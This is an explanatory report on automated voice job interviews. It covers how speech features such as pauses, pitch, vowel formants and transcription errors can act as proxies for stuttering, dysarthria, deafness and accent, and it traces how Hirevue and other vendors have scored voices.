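# Speech features in automated job interviews as proxies for disability and national origin

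## What is an automated voice interview, and what can it measure?

An automated voice interview is an audio or video job interview in which software asks the questions, scores the answers, or both. Employers mostly use these interviews early in hiring, to decide which of many applicants a recruiter should meet. The recording captures each applicant's accent, speaking rate, pauses and tone of voice as well as their answers. These features differ between people partly because of where they grew up, whether they stutter and whether they could hear as children.

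In a one-way, or asynchronous, interview, the applicant sees a question on a screen and records an answer alone. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues) describes a typical case with five or six questions and about three minutes allowed for each, though answers average a minute and three quarters. Four of its five authors worked for Hirevue, an American interview vendor. Some one-way interviews record only sound. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested audio and video versions on applicants for technology jobs, using a platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time.

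In the live format, a program holds a spoken conversation with the applicant. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes its three parts: automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the applicant's speech into text, a large language model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) describes the same chain as typical of voice systems in several industries. Since the language model works from the transcript, a transcription error can lead to a follow-up question that doesn't fit the applicant's answer.

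An AI agent can conduct a live interview without scoring the applicant. Jabarian and Henkel ran an experiment with some 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines, in which an AI agent conducted many of the interviews. Human recruiters then reviewed the recording, the transcript and a standardised test, and made every hiring decision. Of the applicants assigned to the AI agent, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human interviewer. The experiment provides good evidence about using AI to ask questions, but none about using it to score the answers. Other systems also assess applicants. *Better Together* (2025), for example, studies an AI interview that ends with an AI-written report on the applicant's skills.

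Surveys of job seekers show more use of AI interviews than surveys of employers do. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting, which includes reading résumés and scheduling. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) cites a figure from the testing vendor TestGorilla that 21% of US organisations used generative AI to conduct at least the first round of interviews. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 active job seekers in five countries, and 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). Greenhouse also counted written chats, so the share for voice is lower. Employer size probably explains part of the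 remaining gap, because large employers interview more people and are more likely to use AI in HR (60% of the largest organisations and 33% of small ones, according to SHRM).

### One answer, three scoring designs

An applicant for a supervisor's job might answer a question about managing people with "I led a team of nine people", pausing for a second before "nine". How that pause affects the applicant's score, if at all, depends on the design of the scoring system.

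In transcript-only scoring, ASR turns the recording into text, and the scoring model receives only that text. Liff and colleagues converted their transcripts into numbers by counting words and by using BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. For example, BERT represents "green" differently in "green initiative" and "green car". A regression then weighted these numbers into a score for a competency such as problem solving. The one-second pause is lost unless the applicant fills it with an "um" that the ASR writes down. An accent can still affect the score through transcription errors.

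Scoring from acoustic features adds measurements of the sound itself, usually alongside the words. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, built a research model of this kind from mock interviews with 511 college students. It used roughly 7,500 features of wording, 125 of the voice and 250 of the face and body. Such a model measures the pause separately from the words. If longer pauses went with lower ratings in the training data, the pause can lower this applicant's score even when the transcript is perfect.

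A speech language model takes audio directly as input. An audio encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of recorded speech, converts each fraction of a second of sound into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with a written instruction, such as a rating scale, and produces a score or a comment. The numbers combine information about the words and how they were spoken, so a developer can instruct the model to disregard accent but can't delete accent as a separate variable. There is also no transcript to check unless the developer asks for one.

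### What software measures in a voice

Paralinguistic features are measurable properties of how someone speaks, as opposed to the words they say. Several describe prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech. To extract paralinguistic features, software usually cuts the recording into overlapping frames, commonly about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, because a voice changes little within a frame that short.

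| Feature | What it is | How software obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How high or low the voice sounds, which follows how fast the vocal folds vibrate | Finds the interval at which the sound wave repeats; a repeat every 8 milliseconds means 125 vibrations a second |
| Loudness | The strength of the sound | Averages the energy in each frame, often with a correction for the sensitivity of the human ear |
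| Speech rate | Words or syllables per second | Counts words in a time-stamped transcript, or syllable-like peaks of energy, and divides by the time |
| Pause length | The duration of silences within an answer | Labels each frame as speech or silence and measures the silent runs |
| Jitter | Irregular timing from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next | Compares the lengths of successive vibrations |
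| Shimmer | Irregular strength from one vibration to the next | Compares the heights of successive peaks in the sound wave |
| Formants | Resonances of the throat and mouth, which shift with the tongue and lips and distinguish one vowel from another | Estimates the smooth outline of the frequency spectrum and locates its peaks |
| Learned audio embeddings | Long lists of numbers that summarise a stretch of sound | Runs the audio through a trained neural network and reads out its internal values |

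Jitter is simple to calculate by hand. If four successive vibrations last 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds, the neighbours differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds. The average difference is 0.13 milliseconds, and the jitter is that difference as a percentage of the average length, or 1.7%. Shimmer is calculated the same way, using peak heights instead of durations. Embeddings have no such formula, and nobody chose what each number in them should represent. One number may vary with vowel quality, background noise and the speaker's sex all at once.

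A ninety-second answer produces about 9,000 frames, far too many to feed into a simple model one by one. Booth and colleagues reduced each feature to a few statistics per video, including the median, the range and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), and then averaged these over a student's six answers. Such summaries discard the order of events. A long silence while someone thinks can raise the maximum pause in the same way as a long silence while someone who stutters is blocked on a word. A cheap microphone or a noisy room also changes the measured loudness and can make speech harder to distinguish from silence.

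### Counting transcription errors

Engineers judge ASR by its word error rate (WER). They align the software's text with a correct transcript, word by word, and count the fewest changes that would turn the correct version into the software's version:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person spoke. If the software transcribes "I led a team of nine people" as "I let a team of mine people", it has substituted two of the seven words and deleted or inserted none, so the WER is 2/7, or 29%.

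For comparison, Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* puts the average WER of the company's English transcription below 10%, though the rate for some speakers can be much higher. WER also weights every word equally. Had the software written "I led the team of nine persons", the WER would again be 29%, but the transcript would have kept the evidence of leadership that the first version lost.

### From measurements to a score

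To turn a transcript or a table of pitch values into a judgement of the answer, a developer first collects past answers with known results. A training procedure then finds the feature weights that best reproduce those results.

The known result is often a human rating. For each of 15 competencies, Liff and colleagues took about seven questions from real job interviews, with about 317 recorded answers to each question. Trained raters marked the answers on a five-point scale from novice to expert, with written examples of behaviour to anchor the marks. The researchers then fitted regression models, with a penalty for score gaps between demographic groups, and checked them by cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated through all ten, so memorising the training examples could not improve the test results. Booth and colleagues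 had at least three trained raters judge each student's personality and hireability, and used the average.

A model built this way predicts the score the raters would have given. If they marked someone down for an accent, training treats the lower score as correct. Booth and colleagues warn that bias in the ratings will very likely reappear in the model's scores.

Developers can instead train models on job outcomes, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or length of stay. These are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they exist only for people the employer hired, and a single employer may have too few. Liff and colleagues used outcomes only to check the finished models. In one check, they compared the interview scores of 259 call-centre agents with customer satisfaction surveys.

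Such comparisons use the correlation coefficient, r. It is calculated by converting each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, multiplying each person's two converted scores, and averaging the products. It ranges from −1 (one score falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Liff and colleagues report an average r of .66 between the software's scores and the human ratings, and of .24 between the software's scores and job performance at five organisations. The correlation between a selection score and later job performance is called the score's criterion validity.

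To compare those two figures, suppose we pick two applicants at random and guess that the one with the higher software score also did better on the other measure. If both measures follow a bell curve, the guess is right about 73% of the time when r is .66 and about 58% when r is .24, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Close agreement with raters is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts job performance.

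Researchers measure gaps between groups with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 60 points and another 55, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. Liff and colleagues report no disadvantage larger than 0.14 for any group they compared. How much a gap affects who passes depends on the pass mark. If scores are bell-shaped and half of the higher-scoring group passes, 44% of the other group passes at a d of 0.14, and 31% at a d of 0.5. If the pass mark is raised so that only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes, the other group's figures drop to just under 8% and just under 4%.

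Measurement bias means that people who are equal in the quality being measured get different scores because of their group. A gap between groups' average scores does not by itself prove bias. Booth and colleagues give the example of height, where an accurate measure shows that men are taller than women on average.

### Proxies and the two routes to harm

A score can depend on disability or national origin even if neither appears in the data. A proxy is a variable that can stand in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. Long pauses can be a proxy for a stutter, and the formants of certain vowels can be a proxy for a first language. Word choice can also be a proxy. Liff and colleagues cite research that identified age, gender, race and education from the words people use. Booth and colleagues list removing the protected characteristic from the inputs as "fairness through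 unawareness", but this leaves its proxies in place. Features are harder to deal with when they may be proxies but also bear on the work, as clear speech might in a call centre.

Speech that differs from the majority's can lower an applicant's score in two ways. The software can transcribe the words incorrectly, so that "led a team of nine people" is scored as "let a team of mine people". Or it can transcribe every word correctly but also score the sound, so that a pause before "nine" lowers the score of an answer whose content was fine. In Booth and colleagues' terms, the transcription error is deficiency, because it loses relevant information, and scoring the irrelevant pause is contamination, because it adds something that does not belong. Scoring only the transcript avoids using sound directly, but transcription errors can still affect the score. A model that combines a transcript with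 acoustic features is open to both problems, and with a speech language model it may be hard to tell which one lowered a score.

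## Which interview products score the sound of a voice?

Hirevue's standard scored interview used tone of voice and pauses until the company began phasing them out in September 2021. It now scores only a transcript. A newer Hirevue product, launched in June 2026, does score sound, since it grades English partly on fluency and pronunciation. Hirevue's scoring methods have a longer public record than those of most interview vendors, but nearly all of the information here comes from the company's own statements.

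### From voice and face to text

In 2014, Hirevue began selling automated scoring as an add-on to its video interviews. In an early statement on bias, the company wrote that the software analysed the "verbal and nonverbal content" of an interview. In an October 2019 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Press Herald, Hirevue's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, said a half-hour assessment could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The applicant's words and the "audio features" of the voice, such as tone, made up the rest.

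Mondragon gave no separate figure for the voice. EPIC's *In re HireVue*, a page about the privacy group's 2019 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites a slightly different breakdown from the company, with 10% to 30% for facial expressions and the rest for language. It also lists "intonation" and "inflection" among the data HireVue said it collected. The share of a 2019 score that came from sound is therefore unknown.

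Hirevue trained those models on interviews with an employer's current workers in the job, from the weakest performers to the strongest. It matched their answers to results such as sales or how quickly they resolved customer calls, which tied the scores to job outcomes instead of raters' opinions. But if a firm's best sellers shared a regional accent, a model with access to their voices could learn to score that accent higher, whether or not it helped them sell.

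On January 12, 2021, Hirevue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020, because language software had improved so much that facial data added little. EPIC (2021) pointed out the same day that the company would still analyse "speech, intonation, and behavior". Three weeks later, in SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, Hirevue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, confirmed part of this, saying that pauses and tonality were small factors in the models and that the company was reviewing them for bias. In the same article, Kevin Parker, then chief executive, said, "We're not analyzing their accent or their diction." Both statements can be true, but pauses and tone can still be proxies for accent.

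Zuloaga said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact, according to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021). These figures don't separate the voice from the face. They also describe accuracy across all applicants, so the effect on any one applicant could still be large. Suppose a model deducts a tenth of a point, on a ten-point scale, for each second of silence. If most applicants are silent for two to four seconds, the deduction hardly changes their ranking and adds almost nothing to accuracy. But an applicant who stutters and is silent for thirty seconds loses three points.

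In *The latest leap in Hirevue’s assessment technology*, Zuloaga (2021) announced on September 30 that new models would also exclude speech inputs, which she described as "things like variation in tone or pauses". Hirevue would remove them from older models as those came up for review. She gave low predictive value as the reason and did not report what the bias review had found. The new models' power to predict competencies was almost 40% higher on average. Hirevue had changed its transcription service, language model and fairness method at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how much dropping speech inputs contributed, but it suggests that the company could improve its predictions without acoustic features.

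Six months later, Hirevue (2022) stated in a March 2022 summary of its methods that its AI tools did not assess any visual or audio aspects of an interview, including the "sound or tonality of the voice". Neither document gives the date when the last of the older models stopped using speech inputs. Hirevue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) repeats the assurance for a newer set of models, which rely only on what the applicant says.

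### How Hirevue scores a transcript

In its 2026 *AI Readiness Guide*, Hirevue describes three stages:

1. Rev.ai, transcription software from an outside company, turns the recording into text. It runs on Hirevue's own infrastructure.
2. A language model turns the text into numbers. Hirevue has 19 of these models, one for each competency, such as adaptability or problem solving. All are versions of RoBERTa, Meta's refinement of BERT, which Hirevue adapted using more than 1.5 million interview transcripts.
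3. A regression turns the numbers into a score from novice to expert, with a penalty for group gaps, as in Liff and colleagues' study.

The language model represents the transcript of an answer as 768 numbers, and the regression weights them. To explain a score, Hirevue deletes sentences or phrases from the transcript and records how the score changes. In the adaptability model, for example, "deal with challenges" was an important phrase. This method can show which words in the transcript affected the score, but not whether the applicant said them.

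The regression predicts the scores given by a team of about 60 trained raters, two or three of whom marked each answer. Its scores correlate with theirs at .69 on average, close to the .66 that Liff and colleagues reported. The raters worked from video interviews, so they could presumably hear accents, which aren't in the model's input. Any bias against an accent in their marks could still affect the model through wording that speakers with that accent tend to use. The penalty for group gaps may not correct this, because Hirevue describes comparing groups by gender, age, and race or ethnicity, not by accent or disability. Hirevue also removed recordings with audio problems or too few words from the training data. This is ordinary practice, but it may have left fewer examples from people whose speech is hard to transcribe.

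The sound of a voice can still determine whether an applicant gets a score at all. When the software detects too little content in an answer, it leaves the answer unscored and flags it for a person to review. In an undated help page, Hirevue lists a "very strong accent" and an "unintelligible voice" among the common causes of an unusable transcript, along with background noise and low volume. The interview shows an "Insufficient Data Error". Hirevue recommends that employers who watch the videos score these interviews by hand, and that other employers tell the applicant to retake the interview, perhaps on a different device or in a different place.

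For someone with a stutter or a strong accent, a human review may well be fairer than a score based on a garbled transcript. A retake is less useful, since a new microphone can remove a hum but won't change how the applicant speaks. Yet a sample workflow in Hirevue's 2022 *Explainability Statement* shows a retake as the response to insufficient data. Some evidence suggests that the insufficient-data flag falls unevenly across groups, though it concerns short answers rather than accents. Kahn reported that minority applicants more often gave one- or two-word answers, so a disproportionate number of their interviews went to human reviewers.

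### Pronunciation scoring in Hirevue's AI Interviewer

In June 2026, Hirevue (2026) launched AI Interviewer, which holds a spoken conversation with the applicant, after buying technology from Hireguide in March. The product uses different suppliers from the older scored interview. ElevenLabs transcribes the speech, and OpenAI's language models generate the questions, carry on the conversation and summarise it. Speechace receives both the audio and the transcript and grades the applicant's English on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). In the 2026 guide, Hirevue states that this grade includes "spoken-language features such as fluency and pronunciation".

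Hirevue's *AI Interviewer* evaluates the content of answers separately. According to the product page, AI checks each response against criteria for the role and gives its reasons. This evaluation probably uses only text, because the guide lists interview transcripts, but not audio, among the material sent to OpenAI. An applicant's account of leading nine people could therefore meet the employer's criteria while their pronunciation lowers their English grade in the same interview. The employer decides what to do with each result.

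Hirevue's guide lists "speech patterns, accent, or dialect" among the things its models do not consider, but that list applies only to the older AI-scored interviews. The average word error rate below 10% is Rev.ai's, so it doesn't show how accurately ElevenLabs transcribes applicants in AI Interviewer.

Hirevue's October 2026 product list also includes a separate Language Proficiency Test, which covers reading, writing, listening and speaking (Hirevue, 2026). In an overview of its AI products, Hirevue says that an outside company's models assess features such as grammar, vocabulary and fluency, and were trained partly on spoken answers scored by people. But the guide describes the material sent to that company, Pipplet, as "language assessment text". "Fluency" could include speed and pauses if Pipplet's models also receive audio, but it must refer to the wording if they receive only text.

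### Other vendors

Other interview products are harder to compare because their names give little indication of how they score candidates. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, says in SHRM's *The rise of the AI interviewers* that these tools look alike from a distance but are "fundamentally different products". Zoom, for instance, describes BrightHire Screen as an AI interviewer that employers can use alone or with BrightHire's tools for planning interviews and taking notes. A product that fits this description could score only the transcript, use acoustic features or use a speech language model.

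Spark Hire, which sells software for reviewing video interviews, scores applicants' English as strong, neutral or weak. *English proficiency update in AI Video Review* says the score now gives more weight to "clarity and articulation" and less to minor grammar mistakes. The change could help someone who speaks clearly but makes small errors in a second language, and hurt someone with perfect grammar and a strong accent. A transcript doesn't directly record articulation, so the software either uses the audio or estimates clarity from the text, in which case a transcription error could look like unclear speech.

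The 2019 Press Herald article also mentions VCV, a competitor of Hirevue whose software analysed both the voice and the answers in phone interviews. The table compares the products' inputs, as described by vendors or, for VCV, by journalists.

| Product | What it scores | Does it score sound directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Hirevue AI-scored interview, 2019 | Words, voice and face | Yes, including tone |
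| Hirevue AI-scored interview, 2026 | A transcript, for up to 19 competencies | No |
| Hirevue AI Interviewer, 2026 | Answers against the employer's criteria, and level of English | Yes, for the level of English |
| Hirevue Language Proficiency Test, 2026 | Skills including grammar, vocabulary and fluency | Unclear |
| Spark Hire AI Video Review | English proficiency, with an emphasis on clarity and articulation | Unclear |
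| VCV phone interview, 2019 | Voice and answers | Yes, by the Post's account |
| BrightHire Screen | Not specified in Zoom's general description | Unclear |

In 2019 Hirevue said it measured applicants' emotions and apparent enthusiasm. It now says that none of its products uses emotion analysis. Hirevue and Spark Hire do assess speech, as part of an English test. Employers can justify such a test more easily than emotion scoring, at least for jobs that involve talking to English-speaking customers. But pronunciation depends heavily on a person's first language, so a pronunciation score may be a closer proxy for national origin than an enthusiasm score was.

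### What outsiders can verify

Hirevue declined to open its system to an independent audit in 2019, but later commissioned several. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) did the first, which Hirevue released in January 2021. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and recommended that the company investigate possible bias in how it assessed people with different accents. The audit covered only a pre-built assessment for early-career applicants. Parker told SHRM that Hirevue had thousands of customised models at different companies at the time. The audit came out eight months before Hirevue announced the end of speech inputs, so it isn't evidence that the company removed them.

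Later audits examined Hirevue's psychological measurements, its consulting procedures and its methods for measuring bias. According to Hirevue (2024), the UK's data protection regulator reviewed the 2022 explainability statement, but that statement only describes the software, so reviewing it would not have tested how the software works in practice.

Hirevue's own descriptions conflict. On one undated help page, it lists voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rates among what its assessment looks at. On a nearly identical page, it says that "only language-based data is scored". The first page is probably out of date, since it includes facial analysis, which the company stopped putting into new models in 2020. A recruiter who found only that page could not easily tell whether it was current.

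Researchers could test whether sound affects a score by recording the same script in several voices. The transcripts would have to be identical, because a transcription error could also change the score. If the transcripts matched but the scores differed by more than they do when the same recording is scored twice, the software would be using something besides the words. Applicants are unlikely to have access to the transcripts and numerical scores this test requires, and Hirevue recommends that employers leave numerical scores switched off. A vendor or a cooperating employer could run the test, but the result would apply only to the model and settings they used.

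## What does a voice reveal about disability and origin?

Stuttering, Parkinson's disease, deafness and a person's first language all measurably affect their voice, mostly its timing, pitch and vowels. Researchers have trained software to detect several of these, although many of the accuracy figures come from a few dozen speakers or fewer. An interview model can penalise people for a condition without identifying it, if the model gives weight to a speech feature that the condition changes.

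### Stuttering

A person who stutters may repeat a sound or short word, prolong a sound, or stop in a silent block. Many also rephrase or abandon a sentence when they expect to stutter on it, according to *The Link Between Syntactic Complexity and Stuttering‐Like Disfluencies in French Speaking Adults*. Stuttering can therefore change a person's words as well as the timing of their speech, and even a perfect transcript can contain traces of it.

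Yawatkar, Chow and Usler (2025), in *Automatic temporal analysis of speech*, measured the timing of 35 adults who read the same 236-word passage aloud. The 17 who stuttered averaged 128 words a minute and 31 seconds of total pausing, compared with 163 words a minute and 16 seconds for the other 18. Both groups spoke for about 1.25 seconds between pauses, so the extra pausing seems to explain much of the slower pace. One participant stuttered on just under 3% of syllables, below the traditional threshold for stuttering, but made about 100 pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. Nobody in the comparison group made more than 46. Software that measures pauses could therefore register a stutter that a recruiter would hardly notice.

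A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) used these measurements to identify who stuttered, with 86% accuracy. The test set contained only seven of the 35 recordings, and the model classified six correctly. The researchers had also chosen its features because they differed between the groups, apparently across all 35 recordings, which can inflate test accuracy. The recordings of people who stutter came from a public database, while the researchers recruited the comparison group locally. Another type of model averaged 75% accuracy across several splits of the data.

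*Virtual Speech Therapist* (2026) traces a shift in detectors from features that people chose, such as jitter and shimmer, to learned representations. *StutterFuse* (2025), for example, detects stuttering from the embeddings of wav2vec 2.0, a general-purpose model trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The detector's developers left wav2vec 2.0 unchanged and trained only the later stages. The embeddings therefore already contained signs of stuttering, although nobody had trained wav2vec 2.0 to find them.

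### Dysarthria and Parkinson's disease

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders caused by impaired control of the muscles used for speaking. *Multilingual analysis of intelligibility classification using English, Korean, and Tamil dysarthric speech* (2022) compared dysarthric and healthy speakers in three languages. In all three, the dysarthric speakers articulated more slowly, paused more often, held their pitch less steadily and pronounced sounds less accurately. Other aspects of prosody varied with the language, so a detector trained only on English might not work well in other languages.

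Wang and Max (2026) report in *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum* that Parkinson's disease causes one type of dysarthria and that up to 90% of people with Parkinson's eventually develop speech symptoms. They tend to speak more quietly, vary their pitch and loudness less, and pronounce consonants less precisely. Some studies also find more jitter and shimmer. The flat pitch of Parkinson's differs from the unsteady pitch in the three-language comparison. A model that rewards lively intonation would therefore tend to mark down people with Parkinson's, while one that rewards steady pitch would mark down some other dysarthric speakers.

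These changes begin early. *Striatal network dysfunction underlying speech impairment in early Parkinson's disease* found that patients already had flatter pitch and longer pauses than healthy people. The typical pause lasted 0.73 seconds in men with the disease and 0.57 in men without it, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 in women. Women with Parkinson's had slightly shorter pauses than healthy men, so pause length alone is a poor way to identify the disease. The study found no significant difference in how much loudness varied, but *Distinct patterns of speech disorder in early-onset and late-onset de-novo Parkinson's disease* found a clear one in newly diagnosed patients.

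Averages can also hide the people most likely to lose points. *Perceptual and Acoustical Features of Dysarthria in Essential Tremor* reports on 15 people with essential tremor, a condition that causes involuntary shaking. They spoke 3.5 syllables a second on average, almost the same as healthy older adults, but five of them spoke more slowly than the typical range.

Embeddings have outperformed conventional acoustic measurements at detecting dysarthria, according to *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (2026). The paper notes that the datasets for that comparison were small and only in English, and that the embeddings may separate speakers instead of conditions. With so few voices, a model can do well by learning what each person sounds like, which doesn't help it detect dysarthria in someone it hasn't heard before.

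### Deaf speech

People normally correct their speech by listening to themselves, and hearing loss weakens that feedback. *Vowel production of Mandarin-speaking hearing aid users* lists the usual effects as nasal speech, disrupted rhythm, a slower pace and difficulty separating similar consonants, such as "b" and "p". *Assessment of Nasality in Adult Patients with Partial Deafness* cites a 1980 examination of 26 deaf people, 19 of whom had excessive nasal resonance. Such features can contribute to a deaf accent, the characteristic pronunciation of some people who have been deaf since early life.

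Hearing loss in adulthood has milder effects, but software can still measure them. In *Adult Cochlear Implant Users Versus Typical Hearing Persons*, Arias-Vergara, Batliner and colleagues (2022) recorded 74 German speakers who became deaf after learning to talk and now used cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. The implant users read more slowly than 72 people without hearing problems, and their vowels and consonants varied more in length. Their average age was 66, so most were probably older than the typical job applicant. Arias-Vergara and colleagues also cite a study of 91 implant users who had been deaf since before they learned to speak and also spoke more slowly than their peers.

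Deafness can also move the formants of different vowels closer together, which makes the vowels easier to confuse. However, an acoustic measure of clarity may not match what listeners understand. Sevich, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Production Intelligibility Is Associated with Speech Recognition*, asked 37 people to rate how understandable they found words spoken by 15 implant users. The ratings had no detectable relation to how acoustically distinct the vowels were. With only 15 speakers, the study could have missed a modest relation, but it gives some reason to doubt that a pronunciation score measures whether colleagues or customers would understand someone.

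Raghavendra, Lee and Tan (2025), in *Classification of Speech and Associated EEG Responses*, report up to 100% accuracy in telling cochlear implant users from hearing people by voice. Each group had eight speakers. The 100% result came from the energy of the signal, which depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the mouth. They describe splitting the data at random and do not mention using different speakers for training and testing, so the model may have been trained and tested on parts of the same recordings. The accuracy would probably be much lower for new speakers in a real interview.

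### Autism and depression

Autistic children say "um" less often than other children but "uh" about equally often, according to earlier studies that *The Use of Filled Pauses Across Multiple Discourse Contexts* reviews. If the difference persists in adults, it could reach a scoring model through any transcript that keeps filler words. Clinicians also describe some autistic people's intonation as unusually flat or sing-song.

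Severe depression tends to slow speech, lengthen pauses and flatten pitch, which overlaps with the effects of Parkinson's on speech. Because depression can lift, an applicant who gives the same answer a few months apart might get a different score because their voice has changed.

### First language, accent and dialect

*Emblem Gestures Improve Perception and Evaluation of Non-native Speech* explains that a non-native accent arises when the sounds of a first language carry over into a second. Vowels contribute much of this accent. In an experiment with Italian-English bilinguals described in *A conceptual model of second language pronunciation in communicative contexts*, the spacing between the first two formants explained most of the variation in how native listeners judged a vowel.

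The features that mark an accent depend on the speaker's first language. In *Phonological Feature Posteriors and Cue-Specific Accent Perception in Hindi- and Tamil-Accented English*, listeners based their judgements on only some of the variation in the speakers' pronunciation and effectively ignored the rest. A model could use all of it, including differences a recruiter would not notice.

Regional accents and dialects associated with an ethnic group also differ in vowels, rhythm and intonation. African American English, for example, has characteristic patterns of pronunciation and grammar, although not every Black American speaks it. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies of speech software, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report that imbalances in speaking rate, prosody and rhythm can produce stronger bias than demographic labels do, and that datasets rarely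 record these differences. An employer who compares average scores by race could therefore underestimate a penalty that affects only speakers of one dialect.

Embeddings can also retain information about accent when the model was trained for something else. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a trait from a model's internal values. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) applied probes to the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model. The best probe distinguished New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian accents with 97% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common accents. These accents differ a great deal, so we can't infer from this figure how well a probe would separate accents from two neighbouring regions. But the speech language model Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder, so information about accent is available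 to a model that could be asked to judge an interview.

Training a model to transcribe removes some of this information. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) found less recoverable accent in models trained for speech recognition than in HuBERT, which learns from audio without transcripts, though recoverable accent still peaked in Whisper's middle layers. A model's last layers may also contain more than language. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 models that learn from audio alone and found that the deep layers of the larger ones recovered information about who was speaking.

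### How a model comes to use a proxy

Most acoustic features shift in several groups at once, and for ordinary reasons too.

| Feature | Groups in which it tends to shift | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more frequent pauses | People who stutter; people with dysarthria, Parkinson's or depression; some deaf people | Thinking, emphasis, speaking a second language |
| Slower speech | People who stutter; people with dysarthria or depression; deaf people | Age, careful explanation |
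| Flatter pitch | People with Parkinson's or depression; some autistic people | Tiredness, reading from notes |
| Different vowel formants | Deaf people; people with dysarthria or Parkinson's; speakers with a foreign or regional accent | Sex, the size of the throat and mouth |
| More jitter and shimmer | Some people with Parkinson's | A cold, smoking, a poor recording |

A model trained on human ratings can learn to penalise applicants who stutter. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) cites studies in which hiring panels were less likely to recommend these applicants for jobs that require communication. A model trained on such a panel's ratings would learn a negative weight for long pauses, even without data on who stutters, and apply it to every new applicant.

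Unbiased raters would not fully solve the problem. Fluent speakers may pause longer when they don't know what to say. If so, and if few people in the training data stutter, long pauses would predict weaker answers in that data. The model would then apply the same rule to people who pause for other reasons, such as a stutter. Lin and colleagues note that models can also learn to use recording quality as a proxy for marginalised groups, whose recordings more often come from cheap equipment or echoing rooms.

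In a model that adds up weighted features, the gap between two groups' average scores is

gap = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + …

where each w is the weight of a feature and each Δ is the difference between the groups' averages on that feature. Deleting pause length removes one term. When the developer retrains the model, though, the weights on the other features change, and some of those features contain much of the same information. Speech rate is one of them, because a speaker who pauses more takes longer to say the same words. Among the people who stuttered in Yawatkar and colleagues' study, the share of stuttered syllables had a correlation of .76 with total pause time and −.79 with speech rate. Speech rate could therefore replace pause time with almost no loss. Even if the developer removed every measure of timing, sentences that an applicant had reworded to avoid a stutter would remain in the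 transcript.

Removing a trait from an embedding is harder. Lin and colleagues explain that accent, identity and content overlap throughout a recording, so attempts to remove one often damage the others. It is also hard to confirm that a trait is gone. In *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings*, Whealing, Gaizauskas and Hain (2026) trained a system to put the word someone spoke into one embedding and the style of speaking into another. A simple probe could identify the word from the style embedding only 0.17% of the time, but a different measure showed that the style embeddings still varied substantially from word to word. They tested words, not accents, but a vendor who relied on a simple probe could wrongly conclude that accent had been removed.

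### An invented example: a penalty for pauses

In a hypothetical example, an interview model deducts points for pausing. Applicants who stutter give answers as good as everyone else's, but the deduction lowers their scores by 0.5 standard deviations. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If 30% of the other applicants pass, the pass mark is 0.52 standard deviations above their average. It is 1.02 standard deviations above the average of those who stutter, so only about 15% of them pass, half as many as would pass without the deduction.

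A small penalty for pausing could produce a gap of that size. Among Yawatkar and colleagues' participants, those who stuttered paused for about 14 seconds longer in total, on average, than those who did not. That difference is about three times the standard deviation of total pause time among participants who did not stutter, which was 4.7 seconds. If the model deducted a sixth of a standard deviation of the score for every 4.7 seconds of pausing, applicants who stutter would score half a standard deviation lower on average. Yet pauses would account for only about 3% of the variation in scores among applicants who don't stutter.

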